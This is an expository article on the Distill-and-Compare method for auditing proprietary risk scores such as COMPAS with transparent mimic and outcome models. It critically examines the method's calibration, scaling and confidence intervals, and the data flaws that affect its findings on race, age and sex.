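# Distill-and-Compare: auditing black-box risk scores with transparent models

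## The problem and the data the audit needs

A risk score is a number meant to rank people by their likelihood of a future event, such as a new arrest or a loan default. Courts, lenders and employers use these scores in decisions about bail, credit and hiring. A statistical model computes the score from facts about a person, such as age, criminal record and income. The model usually belongs to a company or agency that keeps its workings private. It is called a black-box model because outsiders cannot see how it produces its scores.

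*Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to audit a score under these conditions. The auditor trains one transparent model to imitate the score and a second of the same kind to predict what happened to the people in the records. The auditor then looks for features that affect the two models' predictions differently.

Tan and colleagues point out that owners of proprietary scores often refuse unrestricted queries, and are even less willing to release the form of the model or its training data. An auditor therefore often can't use the obvious method, which is to submit two invented defendants who differ in a single respect and compare their scores.

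COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is the best-known case. Northpointe, a private company now called Equivant, built it to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. After an arrest, pretrial staff go through a long questionnaire with the defendant, and the software turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10. The formula may well be simple, but COMPAS is a black box because intellectual property law protects the formula as a trade secret.

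Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica got hold of the scores without the vendor. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, which produced scores for all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. The reporters kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records. (In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong.)

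ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people with no new arrest within two years, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe defended the score with other measures, mainly how often a given label turned out to be wrong. The groups look much more alike on that measure. By ProPublica's own count, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a medium or high score were arrested again. Later theoretical work showed that a score generally cannot meet several popular standards of fairness at once.

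ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for prior crimes, later recidivism, age and gender, and found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. Distill-and-Compare can be read as a more thorough version of that regression. It fits a curve for each feature instead of a single coefficient, and adds a second model to show how the same features relate to actual outcomes.

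### Two models from one set of records

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers devised it to compress a large, slow model into a small, fast one. They ran examples through the large model and trained the small one on its outputs. Tan and colleagues treat a file of already scored people as a set of teacher outputs. Broward County had already run its defendants through COMPAS, so an auditor who has the scores doesn't need to run it again. The student trained on those scores is the mimic model.

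An auditor needs to be able to interpret the student model, so Tan and colleagues use a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Suppose the baseline is 4, the age curve adds 1.5 for a 22-year-old, and the curve for prior offences subtracts 0.5 for someone with none. A 22-year-old with no prior offences then gets a predicted score of 4 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5, and the auditor can see how much each feature added or subtracted. That amount is called the feature contribution. Their version of the GAM, called iGAM or GA2M, builds its curves out of many small decision trees and can also include terms for pairs of features, such as age and sex.

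The outcome model is a second GAM that uses the same features and people as the first but predicts the recorded outcome. Since both models are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature, such as age, from the other's. Where the two age curves agree, the score treats age about as the outcomes suggest it should, and any difference between them needs an explanation.

Both models include race and sex on purpose, even when the owner of the score leaves them out. If the mimic model assigns a higher contribution to Black defendants, the score differs by race once the other recorded features are held fixed. This does not show that the black-box model takes race as an input. COMPAS does not, which is why its defenders call it race-blind. The score can still differ by race because the model uses a proxy, meaning a feature correlated with race, or other information missing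 from the auditor's data.

Other audits remove, shuffle or obscure a protected feature, such as race or sex, and watch how the predictions change, which requires either querying the model or retraining it. According to Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation With Side Information*, one method, by Datta and colleagues, requires access to the model and knowledge of which inputs it uses. These audits also tend to start from one or two protected features chosen in advance, so they are likely to miss a bias nobody thought to look for.

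With query access, an auditor can change the race field and see directly whether the model's score changes, which Distill-and-Compare can only infer. But changing only the race field would reveal nothing about COMPAS, which has no such field, however much its other inputs stood in for race.

The "side information" in that title is the recorded outcome. The title belongs to an earlier version of the 2018 paper. *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) is another early version, in which the comparison is a hypothesis test for bias. The versions overlap heavily, but the earlier ones give some details of the data that the final one omits.

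### What the auditor must hold

The method runs on what Tan and colleagues call the audit data. For each person the auditor needs:

- the features, or at least some of them
- the risk score that the black-box model assigned
- the outcome that the score was meant to predict.

The outcome is the hardest item to obtain because it takes time to observe. A two-year recidivism score needs two years of follow-up, and a loan has to reach the end of its term. The auditor should also discard any feature that records what happened after the scoring. For instance, Tan and colleagues removed loan payment information from the Lending Club data because it would have revealed the outcome.

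The audit data need not be the owner's training data, and they need not contain every feature the model uses. Missing features are the bigger problem, and the method includes a statistical test for them. The auditor also does not need to know what type of model produced the score.

Tan and colleagues applied the method to four data sets.

| Data set | Risk score | Recorded outcome | Size | Known about the model beforehand |
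|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1 to 10 | New arrest within two years | 6,172 people, 6 features | Very little; race is not an input |
| New York Stop-and-Frisk | 0 to 5 | Possession of a weapon | 126,457 records, 40 features | The whole formula |
| Chicago Strategic Subject List | 0 to 500 | Involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender | 398,684 people on the public list, 16 features | Which 8 features it uses |
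| Lending Club | Grades A1 to G5 | Loan default | 42,506 loans, 28 features | Neither its type nor its inputs |

Three academics, Goel, Rao and Shroff, proposed the Stop-and-Frisk score as a simple rule for estimating whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon: three points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, one point for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues applied the rule to stops from 2012 and treated the resulting scores as if they came from a black box. Because the scoring rule is known, the data set serves as a check on the method.

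Data from Chicago allow a partial check of the same kind. The Chicago Police Department's *Strategic Subject List* contains arrest data from August 2012 to July 2016, with names removed, and a score that the Illinois Institute of Technology developed with a federal grant. According to the accompanying description, the algorithm ranks people on eight attributes, which do not include race or sex. The public file contains those eight and eight others, so an auditor can train the mimic model on all sixteen and see whether it identifies the eight that the algorithm reportedly uses. The number of people on the list comes from DNAinfo (2017), a local news outlet, which also quoted a police spokesman comparing the score to a credit score. About 1,400 people scored 480 or above.

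The COMPAS and Lending Club cases are real audits. Lending Club is an online peer-to-peer lending company that grades every loan it finances. Tan and colleagues used data on loans issued from 2007 to 2011, all of which had ended, about 15 percent of them in default. They believed that this sample resembled the company's training data but that the company probably used some features it does not publish.

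### The recorded outcome as a standard

The outcome model learns from the records, so any flaw in the records carries over into its curves. For COMPAS, the first problem is how reoffending is defined. Northpointe's guide says the score predicts a new offence within two years, but ProPublica counted new arrests, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. ProPublica had little choice, because there is no register of offences themselves.

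An arrest, however, depends on the police as well as on the person. Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that re-arrest is an error-prone measure of re-offending and that the error is correlated with race, partly because policing differs between neighbourhoods. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the outcome model will overestimate their risk. A score could then match the outcome model on race and still be unfair, and a gap between the two models would understate how far the score departs from actual offending.

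The Broward records are flawed even as a count of arrests. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the people in ProPublica's two-year file by the date of their COMPAS screening. ProPublica had collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up and should have been left out. ProPublica left out those with no new arrest but kept those with one, who were screened as late as the end of 2014. The file has 7,214 people, and the 998 screened after 1 April 2014 are all recidivists. Removing them lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent.

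ProPublica's headline contrast still holds after the correction, because the false positive rate counts only people with no new arrest, and the error didn't affect that group. An outcome model is more vulnerable to the error. Tan and colleagues' sample has 6,172 people and a recidivism rate of 46 percent, the same as the sample in ProPublica's regressions, so the surplus recidivists are almost certainly in the audit data too.

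A model trained on these records would overstate the overall risk of a new arrest, but the shapes of its individual curves would probably not change much. If the 998 were a random draw from all recidivists, they would raise the log-odds of a new arrest (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by about 0.37 for everybody, and a GAM would absorb that increase in its baseline. They do resemble a random draw in one respect, since Barenstein found that 62 percent of them had a medium or high COMPAS score, compared with 63 percent of the other recidivists.

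The match is imperfect. Barenstein's counts by race imply a rise of roughly 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.41 for white defendants. This shrinks the gap between the two groups, before any adjustment for other features, from 0.55 to 0.49. By these figures, the faulty file makes COMPAS look slightly harsher on Black defendants, relative to outcomes, than it should. Bias in policing has the opposite effect. The extra recidivists also had less than two years to be rearrested, some only fifteen months, so the file over-represents people who were rearrested quickly. A feature associated with quick rearrest could therefore get slightly too much weight.

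Some outcomes are never recorded. Bao and colleagues note that re-arrests can be observed only for people the court did not detain, so racial disparities in detention also affect the sample used to train the outcome model. In New York, the police could record a weapon only on a person they had stopped.

Lending Club, for example, publishes data on the loans it financed, and an applicant without a loan cannot repay or default. The outcome model therefore describes default among applicants who passed the company's screening. If the company lends to applicants with a poor credit history only when they have other strengths, a poor history will look less risky among the funded loans than it would among all applicants. A score that gives it heavy weight may then seem too severe when it is about right.

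## Building the two models and comparing them

### Calibrating the score

Before training either model, the auditor checks how the score relates to the outcome. For each band of the score, the auditor calculates the share of people who had the outcome, converts it to log-odds and plots it against the score. The plot uses log-odds because the outcome model adds up its contributions on that scale. A share of 20 percent becomes ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, 50 percent becomes zero, and 80 percent becomes +1.39.

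For COMPAS and Stop-and-Frisk, Tan and colleagues found that the points lie close to a straight line, so they used both scores unchanged. The Chicago score is fairly flat up to about 350 and then bends sharply upward, and the Lending Club grades also depart from a straight line. For these two, they fitted a monotonic spline, a smooth curve that never turns downward, to convert each raw score into a new one that has a straight-line relation to the log-odds. The mimic model is trained to predict this transformed score, and the outcomes are left unchanged.

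Tan and colleagues suggest two reasons for a bend. The score may have been well calibrated on the owner's data, but the audit data contain a different mix of people. Or the owner may have stretched the part of the scale where fine distinctions matter and compressed the rest. In both cases the bend distorts a sound score, so it makes sense to undo it. The step therefore assumes that the underlying score is monotonic and well calibrated.

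But the black-box model may be wrong. The Chicago formula might separate people with scores below 350 by facts that have little to do with shootings. Calibration would almost eliminate those distinctions before the audit began. If the police treated someone with a score of 300 differently from someone with a score of 200, they would be acting on a difference that the auditor had mostly removed.

Calibration can't hide everything, since a monotonic curve changes the distances between people's scores but never reverses their order. The same curve also applies to everyone, so if Black and white people with the same score have different outcome rates, they still do after the transformation. In *Auditing Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues note that a score can be well calibrated overall but not within subgroups, and they cite Corbett-Davies and colleagues' example of a well-calibrated classifier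 designed to hide racial disparities. An auditor can look for such disparities by drawing the first plot separately for each group.

A sharp bend in the calibration curve also makes a feature's effect depend on a person's other features. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature adds 100 points to a score, and that the calibration curve rises by 0.1 between 200 and 300 but by 1.5 between 400 and 500. After calibration, the feature adds 0.1 for someone who would otherwise score 200 and 1.5 for someone who would otherwise score 400. A score that was a plain sum before calibration no longer is, and a single curve for the feature can only show some average of the two effects. Training a second mimic model on the raw score is therefore worthwhile, because comparing the two shows which patterns depend on the transformation.

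### Training the models

For the mimic model, write S(xₜ) for the score of person t, calibrated if necessary, Ŝ(xₜ) for the model's prediction, and T for the number of people. Training minimises the mean squared error:

L(mimic) = (1/T) Σ (S(xₜ) − Ŝ(xₜ))²

Missing a score by two points costs four times as much as missing it by one.

The outcome model predicts a probability, so it needs a different measure of error. Let Oₜ be 1 if the person had the outcome and 0 if not, and let pₜ be the predicted probability. Training minimises the log loss:

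L(outcome) = −(1/T) Σ [Oₜ log pₜ + (1 − Oₜ) log(1 − pₜ)]

Only one of the two terms counts for any given person. For someone whom the police did arrest again, a prediction of 0.8 costs 0.22 and a prediction of 0.2 costs 1.61. (The formula that Tan and colleagues printed lacks the minus sign. Minimising it as it stands would favour the worst predictions, so this is clearly a misprint.)

Both models have the same form:

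g(E[y]) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the score or the outcome, E[y] is its expected value for a person with these features, h₀ is the baseline, hᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of feature i, and hᵢⱼ is the optional term for a pair of features. The function g leaves a score unchanged and turns a probability into log-odds.

Classical GAMs fit their curves with splines. iGAM uses boosting, which adds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Each tree can use only one feature or one pair of features, so the trees that use only age add up to the age curve. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds of boosting and kept the number that gave the lowest error on separate validation records.

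Distill-and-Compare also centres every curve on zero. Otherwise, adding 1 to the age curve and subtracting 1 from the curve for prior offences would leave the predictions unchanged, so the height of each curve would be arbitrary. The auditor then takes the difference for each feature, shᵢ(xᵢ) − ohᵢ(xᵢ), where shᵢ is the feature's contribution in the mimic model and ohᵢ is its contribution in the outcome model.

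### Why the two models have to match

Subtracting one curve from the other is informative only if the two would match when the score and the outcomes follow the same pattern. Tan and colleagues therefore require both models to use the same model class, records and features.

Both models need to come from the same class so that their curves can be compared. Many models are not sums of curves, and such a model can be summarised as a sum in more than one way. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, examined four methods, including distillation into an additive model, and showed that they represent the non-additive part of a black-box model differently. Two curves from different methods could therefore disagree even if the score and the outcomes did not. Using one method for both removes this source of disagreement, though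 a difference in how features interact can still show up as a difference between single-feature curves.

Because both models are trained on the same records, chance peculiarities of the sample affect both. Using the same features matters because a model divides an effect among correlated features. If only the outcome model included income, the mimic model's race curve would absorb part of income's effect, while the outcome model's would not.

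A version of this problem remains even when both models are given the same features. In the Chicago data, the outcome model gives weight to eight features that the police say their algorithm does not use, and this alters its curves for the other eight. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend training the outcome model twice, once on all available features and once on only those that the black-box model uses. The auditor has to know which features those are, and nobody outside the company knew this for COMPAS.

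Both models should include protected features such as race. If the auditor leaves out race, its association with the score spreads over correlated features such as income and education, where it is hard to find. Including race puts this association in a separate curve. Tan and colleagues also suggest that a flat race curve in the mimic model is informative about whether the black-box model uses race and whether it is biased by race.

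The second inference is too strong. For example, a score might depend only on neighbourhood, in a city where Black residents live mostly in high-scoring neighbourhoods. If the audit data include neighbourhood, the mimic model can reproduce the score from that feature alone, and its race curve will be flat even though Black residents get higher scores on average.

Other models fit these requirements less well. The structure of a decision tree can change greatly from one sample to the next, so a difference between two trees may be due to sampling alone. Random forests and neural networks have no separate contribution for each feature that an auditor could subtract. An auditor can estimate these contributions afterwards, for instance with partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. But Tan and colleagues warn that such methods may ignore correlations between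 features or rely on combinations of values that hardly occur in the data.

Linear and logistic regression are the closest alternatives to GAMs. They are also additive, and statisticians have a standard theory for the uncertainty of their coefficients. For a categorical feature such as race, they are equivalent to a GAM because they give each category its own number, but they fit age with a single slope. When Tan and colleagues repeated the COMPAS comparison with linear and logistic regression, they found no significant difference on age between the mimic and outcome models. The GAMs had shown a clear difference at ages 18 and 19, where the mimic model assigned low risk and the outcome model assigned the highest risk. Few defendants are that young, so they have little influence on a slope fitted to everyone.

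### Putting the contributions in the same units

The COMPAS mimic model's contributions are in points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the outcome model's are in log-odds, so subtracting 0.25 log-odds from one COMPAS point is meaningless. For Chicago and Lending Club, calibration solves this by putting the score on the log-odds scale. Tan and colleagues skipped calibration for COMPAS because the plot was a straight line, but the auditor still needs the line's slope, or some substitute for it, to convert points into log-odds.

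The three versions of the work handle the problem differently. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues standardised every curve separately:

h*(x) = (h(x) − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h)

The standardised contributions have no units, so subtracting them is at least legitimate. But standardising removes the size of the effect, and for a feature with two values it leaves only the sign. Suppose the contributions are a for men and b for women, with equal weight on each. The mean is (a + b)/2 and the standard deviation is |a − b|/2. The standardised contribution for men is then (a − b)/|a − b|, which is +1 if a is larger and −1 if b is.

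A model that adds two points for men and a model that adds a hundredth of a log-odds unit would thus look identical. If the second model instead subtracted a hundredth, the two would look as different as possible. Weighting by the number of people doesn't help, because with 19 percent women, as in the COMPAS data, the values become about +0.48 for men and −2.06 for women whatever the size of the effect. With this method, the comparison for sex can show only whether the two models rank men and women in the same order.

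Features with more values keep the shape of their curves but lose the overall size. The distortion is worst for a feature that the black-box model ignores. Its curve in the mimic model is nearly flat, with small random bumps, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation magnifies those bumps until they look like a real effect.

In *Auditing Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues multiplied one whole model by a single number so that both models' predictions had the same standard deviation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the standard deviation is 2 points for the mimic model's predictions and 0.8 log-odds units for the outcome model's. Multiplying the mimic model by 0.4 makes them equal, and a contribution of 1 point for some group becomes 0.4. Because every feature gets the same factor, a large effect stays large relative to the others in its model.

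Their reason was that a mimic model's predictions vary less than the scores it imitates. Extreme scores are often partly due to facts missing from the audit data, and without those facts the model predicts scores closer to the average.

Matching the spreads has a drawback: it makes each feature's contribution depend on all the others. In a hypothetical example with two uncorrelated features, age and prior offences each contribute a standard deviation of 0.6 in the outcome model. The score treats age the same way but gives prior offences double the weight, so they contribute 1.2. The predictions then have standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.34, and the auditor multiplies the mimic model by 0.63 to match them. This reduces age's contribution from 0.6 to 0.38, so the score seems to give age too little weight, even though its only error is overweighting prior offences.

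In the final text, Tan and colleagues omit the rescaling step and do not explain how they put the raw COMPAS contributions on the outcome model's scale. The obvious candidate for the conversion factor is the slope of the calibration plot. If the log-odds of a new arrest rose by 0.2 for each COMPAS point, an auditor would multiply every contribution in the mimic model by 0.2. This conversion provides a sensible benchmark, because the two sets of curves should roughly coincide if the recorded features do not help predict the outcome further among people with the same score.

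Some findings don't depend on the choice of factor, because multiplying a curve by a positive number cannot change where it rises and falls, or turn a positive contribution into a negative one. But the factor does affect comparisons of size. If both models assign Black defendants a positive contribution, the factor determines which contribution is larger, and so whether the score appears too harsh or too lenient.

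### Telling differences from noise

Even when they use the same units, two models of the same pattern will differ a little by chance. Tan and colleagues estimate the size of these chance differences with the bootstrap of little bags, a method Sexton and Laake devised for models that average over many resampled data sets.

The auditor first sets aside 15 percent of the records as a test set, then randomly splits the rest into training records (70 percent of the total) and validation records (15 percent) and trains both models on that split. The auditor draws K test sets in all and repeats the split and training L times for each, which produces K × L versions of each curve. The estimated contribution is the mean of all these versions. To estimate its variance, the auditor averages the L versions that share a test set and takes the variance of the K averages.

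Since both models use the same splits, the auditor can also measure how far their curves move together. This covariance enters the variance of the difference:

Var(sh − oh) = Var(sh) + Var(oh) − 2 Cov(sh, oh)

The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. As an invented example, suppose a group's contribution is 0.40 in the mimic model, after conversion, and 0.25 in the outcome model, with variances of 0.0025 and 0.0049 and a covariance of 0.001.

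| | Variance of the difference | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the covariance | 0.0025 + 0.0049 − 0.0020 = 0.0054 | 0.15 ± 0.144 |
| Without it | 0.0025 + 0.0049 = 0.0074 | 0.15 ± 0.169 |

Only the first interval excludes zero. Some of the noise in the two contributions comes from the same people and cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. Leaving out a positive covariance would therefore make the difference look more uncertain than it is.

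These intervals are pointwise, meaning each applies to one value of one feature, such as age 50. An auditor who inspects many values should expect some false alarms. With twenty independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is 64 percent. Comparisons at neighbouring ages are not independent, so the chance would be lower for an age curve. The problem is still serious for a method whose claimed advantage is that the auditor need not know in advance where to look.

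A uniform interval covers the whole curve at once, so it needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. A simple correction for twenty comparisons raises the multiplier to about 3.02. The interval in the example then becomes 0.15 ± 0.222, and the difference is no longer significant. Tan and colleagues mention that an auditor can adjust the multiplier in this way, but they report pointwise intervals.

Tan and colleagues also describe their variance estimate as conservative, meaning that it overstates the true variability. Some overstatement is to be expected, because their formula includes leftover noise from within each bag. Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, show that this noise is part of the variance between bags, and they subtract it. The excess shrinks as the number of inner splits grows.

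The heavy overlap between samples, however, may make the intervals too narrow. Athey and colleagues draw each bag from a random half of the records, whereas Tan and colleagues' outer samples each contain 85 percent of them. For a simple average, the variance between samples of m records out of n is proportional to 1/m − 1/n. Half-samples give 1/n, which is the variance the auditor wants, but 85 percent samples give only 0.18/n, which would make the interval less than half as wide as it should be. The true shortfall may be smaller, because boosted curves are not simple averages and the leftover noise adds some variance, but the published intervals are still not guaranteed to be wide enough. Tan and colleagues cite Athey and colleagues for the consistency of the estimate, but that proof concerns forests and half-samples.

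*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang et al., 2026) gives more reason for caution. It covers this class of GAM under its newer name and shares an author, Hooker, with Distill-and-Compare. Its simulations used data generated from known curves, with 1,000 records in each set. Nominal 95 percent intervals computed from 250 bootstrap refits contained the true value only 29 to 51 percent of the time, depending on the number of features.

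That experiment used an ordinary bootstrap and tested the model's overall prediction. The difference between two curves may be more reliable, because errors that both models share cancel out. But a difference whose interval barely excludes zero, like the 0.15 ± 0.144 above, is weak evidence.

Fang and colleagues propose a replacement that averages the trees instead of summing them, which lets them mathematically derive intervals for each curve. In the same tests, the intervals' coverage was about 95 percent. Their theory applies to numerical targets with constant noise, and they leave yes-or-no outcomes to future work, so the method could be used for the mimic model but not yet for the outcome model.

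An auditor still has to resample, preferably with half-samples, to get intervals for the difference between the two models. The auditor can also test these intervals by replacing the real outcomes with simulated ones, drawn at random from the probabilities implied by the converted mimic model. The true difference is then zero for every feature, so any interval that excludes zero is a false alarm.

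## What the audits of four risk scores found

### Two checks against known answers

For the Stop-and-Frisk score, whose formula is known, Tan and colleagues trained a mimic model on all 40 features of the 126,457 records. It recovered the formula's weights of 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other 37 features a weight of zero.

This test is about as easy as possible. The score is a plain sum of three yes-or-no features, which a GAM can represent exactly, and the audit data contain all three. The score has no noise, so the correct weights reproduce it exactly. In most data, a model can shift weight from one feature to a correlated one with little loss of accuracy, but here almost any such shift would cause errors. Linear regression did equally well. The result shows that the software works, but a commercial score may have curved effects, rounding and inputs the auditor has never seen.

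The Chicago score is a more realistic case, because the police published the list of inputs but not the formula. The mimic model, trained on all 16 features in the file, assigned clear contributions to the eight the police say their algorithm uses and almost none to the other eight, which include race and sex. This supports both the method and the police's description of their algorithm.

Having every input in the Chicago file helped the audit. A mimic model gives weight to race only if race helps predict the score among people who are alike on the other recorded features, and in Chicago it did not. If the police had withheld three of the eight inputs, and those three had been correlated with race, the mimic model would probably have used race as a partial substitute for them, even though the algorithm does not use race.

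The outcome model gave weight to the eight unused features, so they carry information about who will be involved in a shooting. Tan and colleagues note that the police could have used this information and chose not to. Under the method, this counts as a difference between the two models on race and sex, but it arises because the police left race and sex out, and removing it would mean scoring people by race and sex. A gap on a protected feature is therefore not always a sign of unfair treatment.

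### What a flat race curve shows

Tan and colleagues argue that leaving race out of a risk score's inputs does not make the score unbiased, although owners often defend their scores this way. If the outcomes used to train a model are biased, the model can still learn that bias from income, education or anything else correlated with race. Deleting race would work only if it were uncorrelated with every other feature and combination of features, which does not happen in real data of any size. Instead, deletion spreads the bias over many features, where it is harder to find and correct, and lets the owner wrongly claim that the model is unbiased.

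The same reasoning counts against Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a flat race curve in the mimic model is evidence of an unbiased score. If a black-box model can spread racial bias over income and education, a mimic model with the same features can reproduce the bias through them and still show a flat race curve. In a preprint, Tan and colleagues had put their claim more strongly, writing "indicates" instead of "suggests".

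The same score can produce different race curves depending on which variables the audit data include. In the earlier example of a score based on neighbourhood, suppose that everyone in one half of a city scores 7 and everyone in the other half scores 3, and that 80 percent of Black residents but only 20 percent of white residents live in the high-scoring half. Black residents then average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2, and white residents average 3.8. If the audit data include neighbourhood, the mimic model reproduces the score from neighbourhood alone and the race curve is flat. If the data include neither neighbourhood nor anything that could replace it, the race curve shows the whole gap of 2.4 points.

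Economists and legal scholars call this problem included-variable bias. Controlling for a proxy hides the discrimination that works through it. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders deny mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods. An analysis that controlled for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination, even though lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

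The outcome model can help reveal some bias that acts through features correlated with race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court reviewed a company's rule that employees needed a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded most Black employees, and the Court found that it had little to do with job performance. If an auditor applied Distill-and-Compare to those promotion decisions, the race curve might well be flat. But the diploma curve would be steep in the mimic model and nearly flat in an outcome model trained on job performance. The auditor would see that the company gave diplomas too much weight, but would still have to work out that this mainly hurt Black employees. An audit for racial bias therefore has to examine the gaps between the two models on every feature correlated with race.

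Jung and colleagues propose a more direct test. They estimate each person's risk from all the available information, then compare how groups are treated while controlling only for that estimate. A feature such as neighbourhood then matters only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. They applied the test to 2.2 million stops by the New York police between 2008 and 2011, and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying one. These gaps were substantially larger than those from a regression that controlled for every recorded feature. An auditor who has trained an outcome model already has the risk estimates this test needs.

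A race curve can also be flat because of the way the GAM was trained. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of GAM on the COMPAS data to predict a new arrest. One kind, also used in Distill-and-Compare, works through the features in turn, while another always picks the feature that reduces the error most. The two were almost equally accurate, ranking a random recidivist above a random non-recidivist 74.3 and 74.5 percent of the time. But the second showed little or no effect of race or sex, because stronger features correlated with them had already accounted for it. Distill-and-Compare used a type of GAM that is less likely to hide an effect of race, but an auditor who used a different type could get a flat curve from the same records.

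### COMPAS

COMPAS has no published formula to check the audit against. The two models agree best on prior offences, where their confidence intervals overlap through most of the range. The largest difference is above 30 priors, where the intervals are very wide. Tan and colleagues say this agreement increases their confidence that the mimic model represents COMPAS faithfully. The agreement is fairly weak evidence, because the number of priors could be a proxy for related questionnaire answers in both models.

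The age curves are also very similar between 20 and 70, but at 18 and 19 only the mimic model assigns low risk. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models*, Tan and colleagues called this an "interesting bias favoring young offenders".

There are reasons to doubt both halves of this result. Barenstein points out that ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, when it collected the data, although the county had screened people in 2013 and 2014. Anyone recorded as 18 was therefore a minor at screening. Anyone recorded as 19 turned 18 after 1 April 2014, so those who were adults at screening were screened after that date. But ProPublica's file includes people screened after that date only if they were recidivists. Any non-recidivist recorded as 18 or 19 was therefore a minor when the county scored them. If the county scored few minors, nearly everyone recorded at these ages is a recidivist. The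 extra recidivists may have little effect on most of the outcome model's curves, but they could produce the high risk at 18 and 19 by themselves.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to isolate the effect of age on COMPAS. They rebuilt the data with ages at screening and looked at the lowest raw score (the number that COMPAS converts to the scale from 1 to 10) at each age, mostly among people with no criminal history. This minimum fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33 and more slowly after that. If they are right, being young raises a COMPAS score, and the low risk for young people in the mimic model must come from something else, such as questionnaire answers that are missing from the audit data.

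The conclusion for people over 70 changed between versions of the paper. Tan and colleagues first wrote that the outcome model was too uncertain at these ages to conclude that the two models disagreed. In the published version, they report evidence of disagreement, because the intervals do not overlap. The sample is the same size in both versions, but the method of putting the two models on one scale is different. Only 0.5 percent of the sample, about 31 people, is over 70, so the more cautious reading is safer.

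The finding on race is based on far more people: 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, according to Chang and colleagues. The mimic model assigns a higher contribution to African Americans, and a lower one to Caucasians, than the outcome model does. All versions of the paper report the gap in the same direction. But both models appear to rate African Americans as higher risk, so the size of the gap, and possibly its direction, depends on how COMPAS points are converted to log-odds. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded outcomes may reflect discrimination, in which case the reported gap is too small.

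The link between race and the score does not come from the surplus recidivists. Rudin and colleagues reran ProPublica's regression on their own version of the data, which left out anyone with less than two years of follow-up. The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.52, compared with 0.48 in ProPublica's version. (They consider the regression a poor guide to how COMPAS works.)

In the early manuscript, Tan and colleagues also reported that COMPAS apparently treats Native Americans as a high-risk group, although the outcome model rated them as relatively low risk. The sample has only 11 Native Americans, and the published paper does not mention the result. A heading in the manuscript says that COMPAS "is biased for some age and race groups". The published version says instead that COMPAS disagrees with the outcomes for those groups, a description that fits the evidence better.

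COMPAS scores differ by race among people with the same recorded features, apparently by more than re-arrest rates do, but this does not show that COMPAS takes race as an input. The questionnaire also covers work and schooling, which are missing from the audit data, and those answers could produce the difference even if race is not an input. Rudin and colleagues argue, about ProPublica's regression, that an accurate model of COMPAS can depend on race even if COMPAS does not.

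The effect of sex is reversed, with the mimic model assigning women a higher risk than the outcomes support and men a lower one. Part of this would be expected from any score that ignores sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that women usually pose a lower risk of future violence than men with similar criminal records, so a gender-neutral score tends to overestimate women's risk. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for women. Where this is the cause, the remedy is to add sex to the model.

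But a score that ignored sex would give a flat curve in the mimic model, not a reversed one, and the evidence for a reversal is weak. ProPublica's regression found that women had about 25 percent higher odds of a medium or high score than comparable men (a coefficient of 0.22). In the rerun by Rudin and colleagues, the coefficient was 0.12 with a standard error of 0.085, which is not distinguishable from zero. A single number for sex may also be too simple. When Tan and colleagues allowed interactions between pairs of features, both models raised the risk for women with more than 10 to 20 priors and lowered it for women with few, but made almost no such adjustment for men.

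Tan and colleagues present the results on young defendants and on women as examples of the unexpected biases their method is meant to find. These results are less certain than the result on race, a bias people were already looking for.

Tan and colleagues offer four possible explanations for the differences. The first is that the models may be inaccurate for groups with little data. In the sample, 3 percent of people (about 185) are aged 18 to 20, 0.5 percent (about 31) are over 70, and 19 percent (1,175) are female. This explanation is convincing for the two age groups but less so for women, and it can't account for the gap on race.

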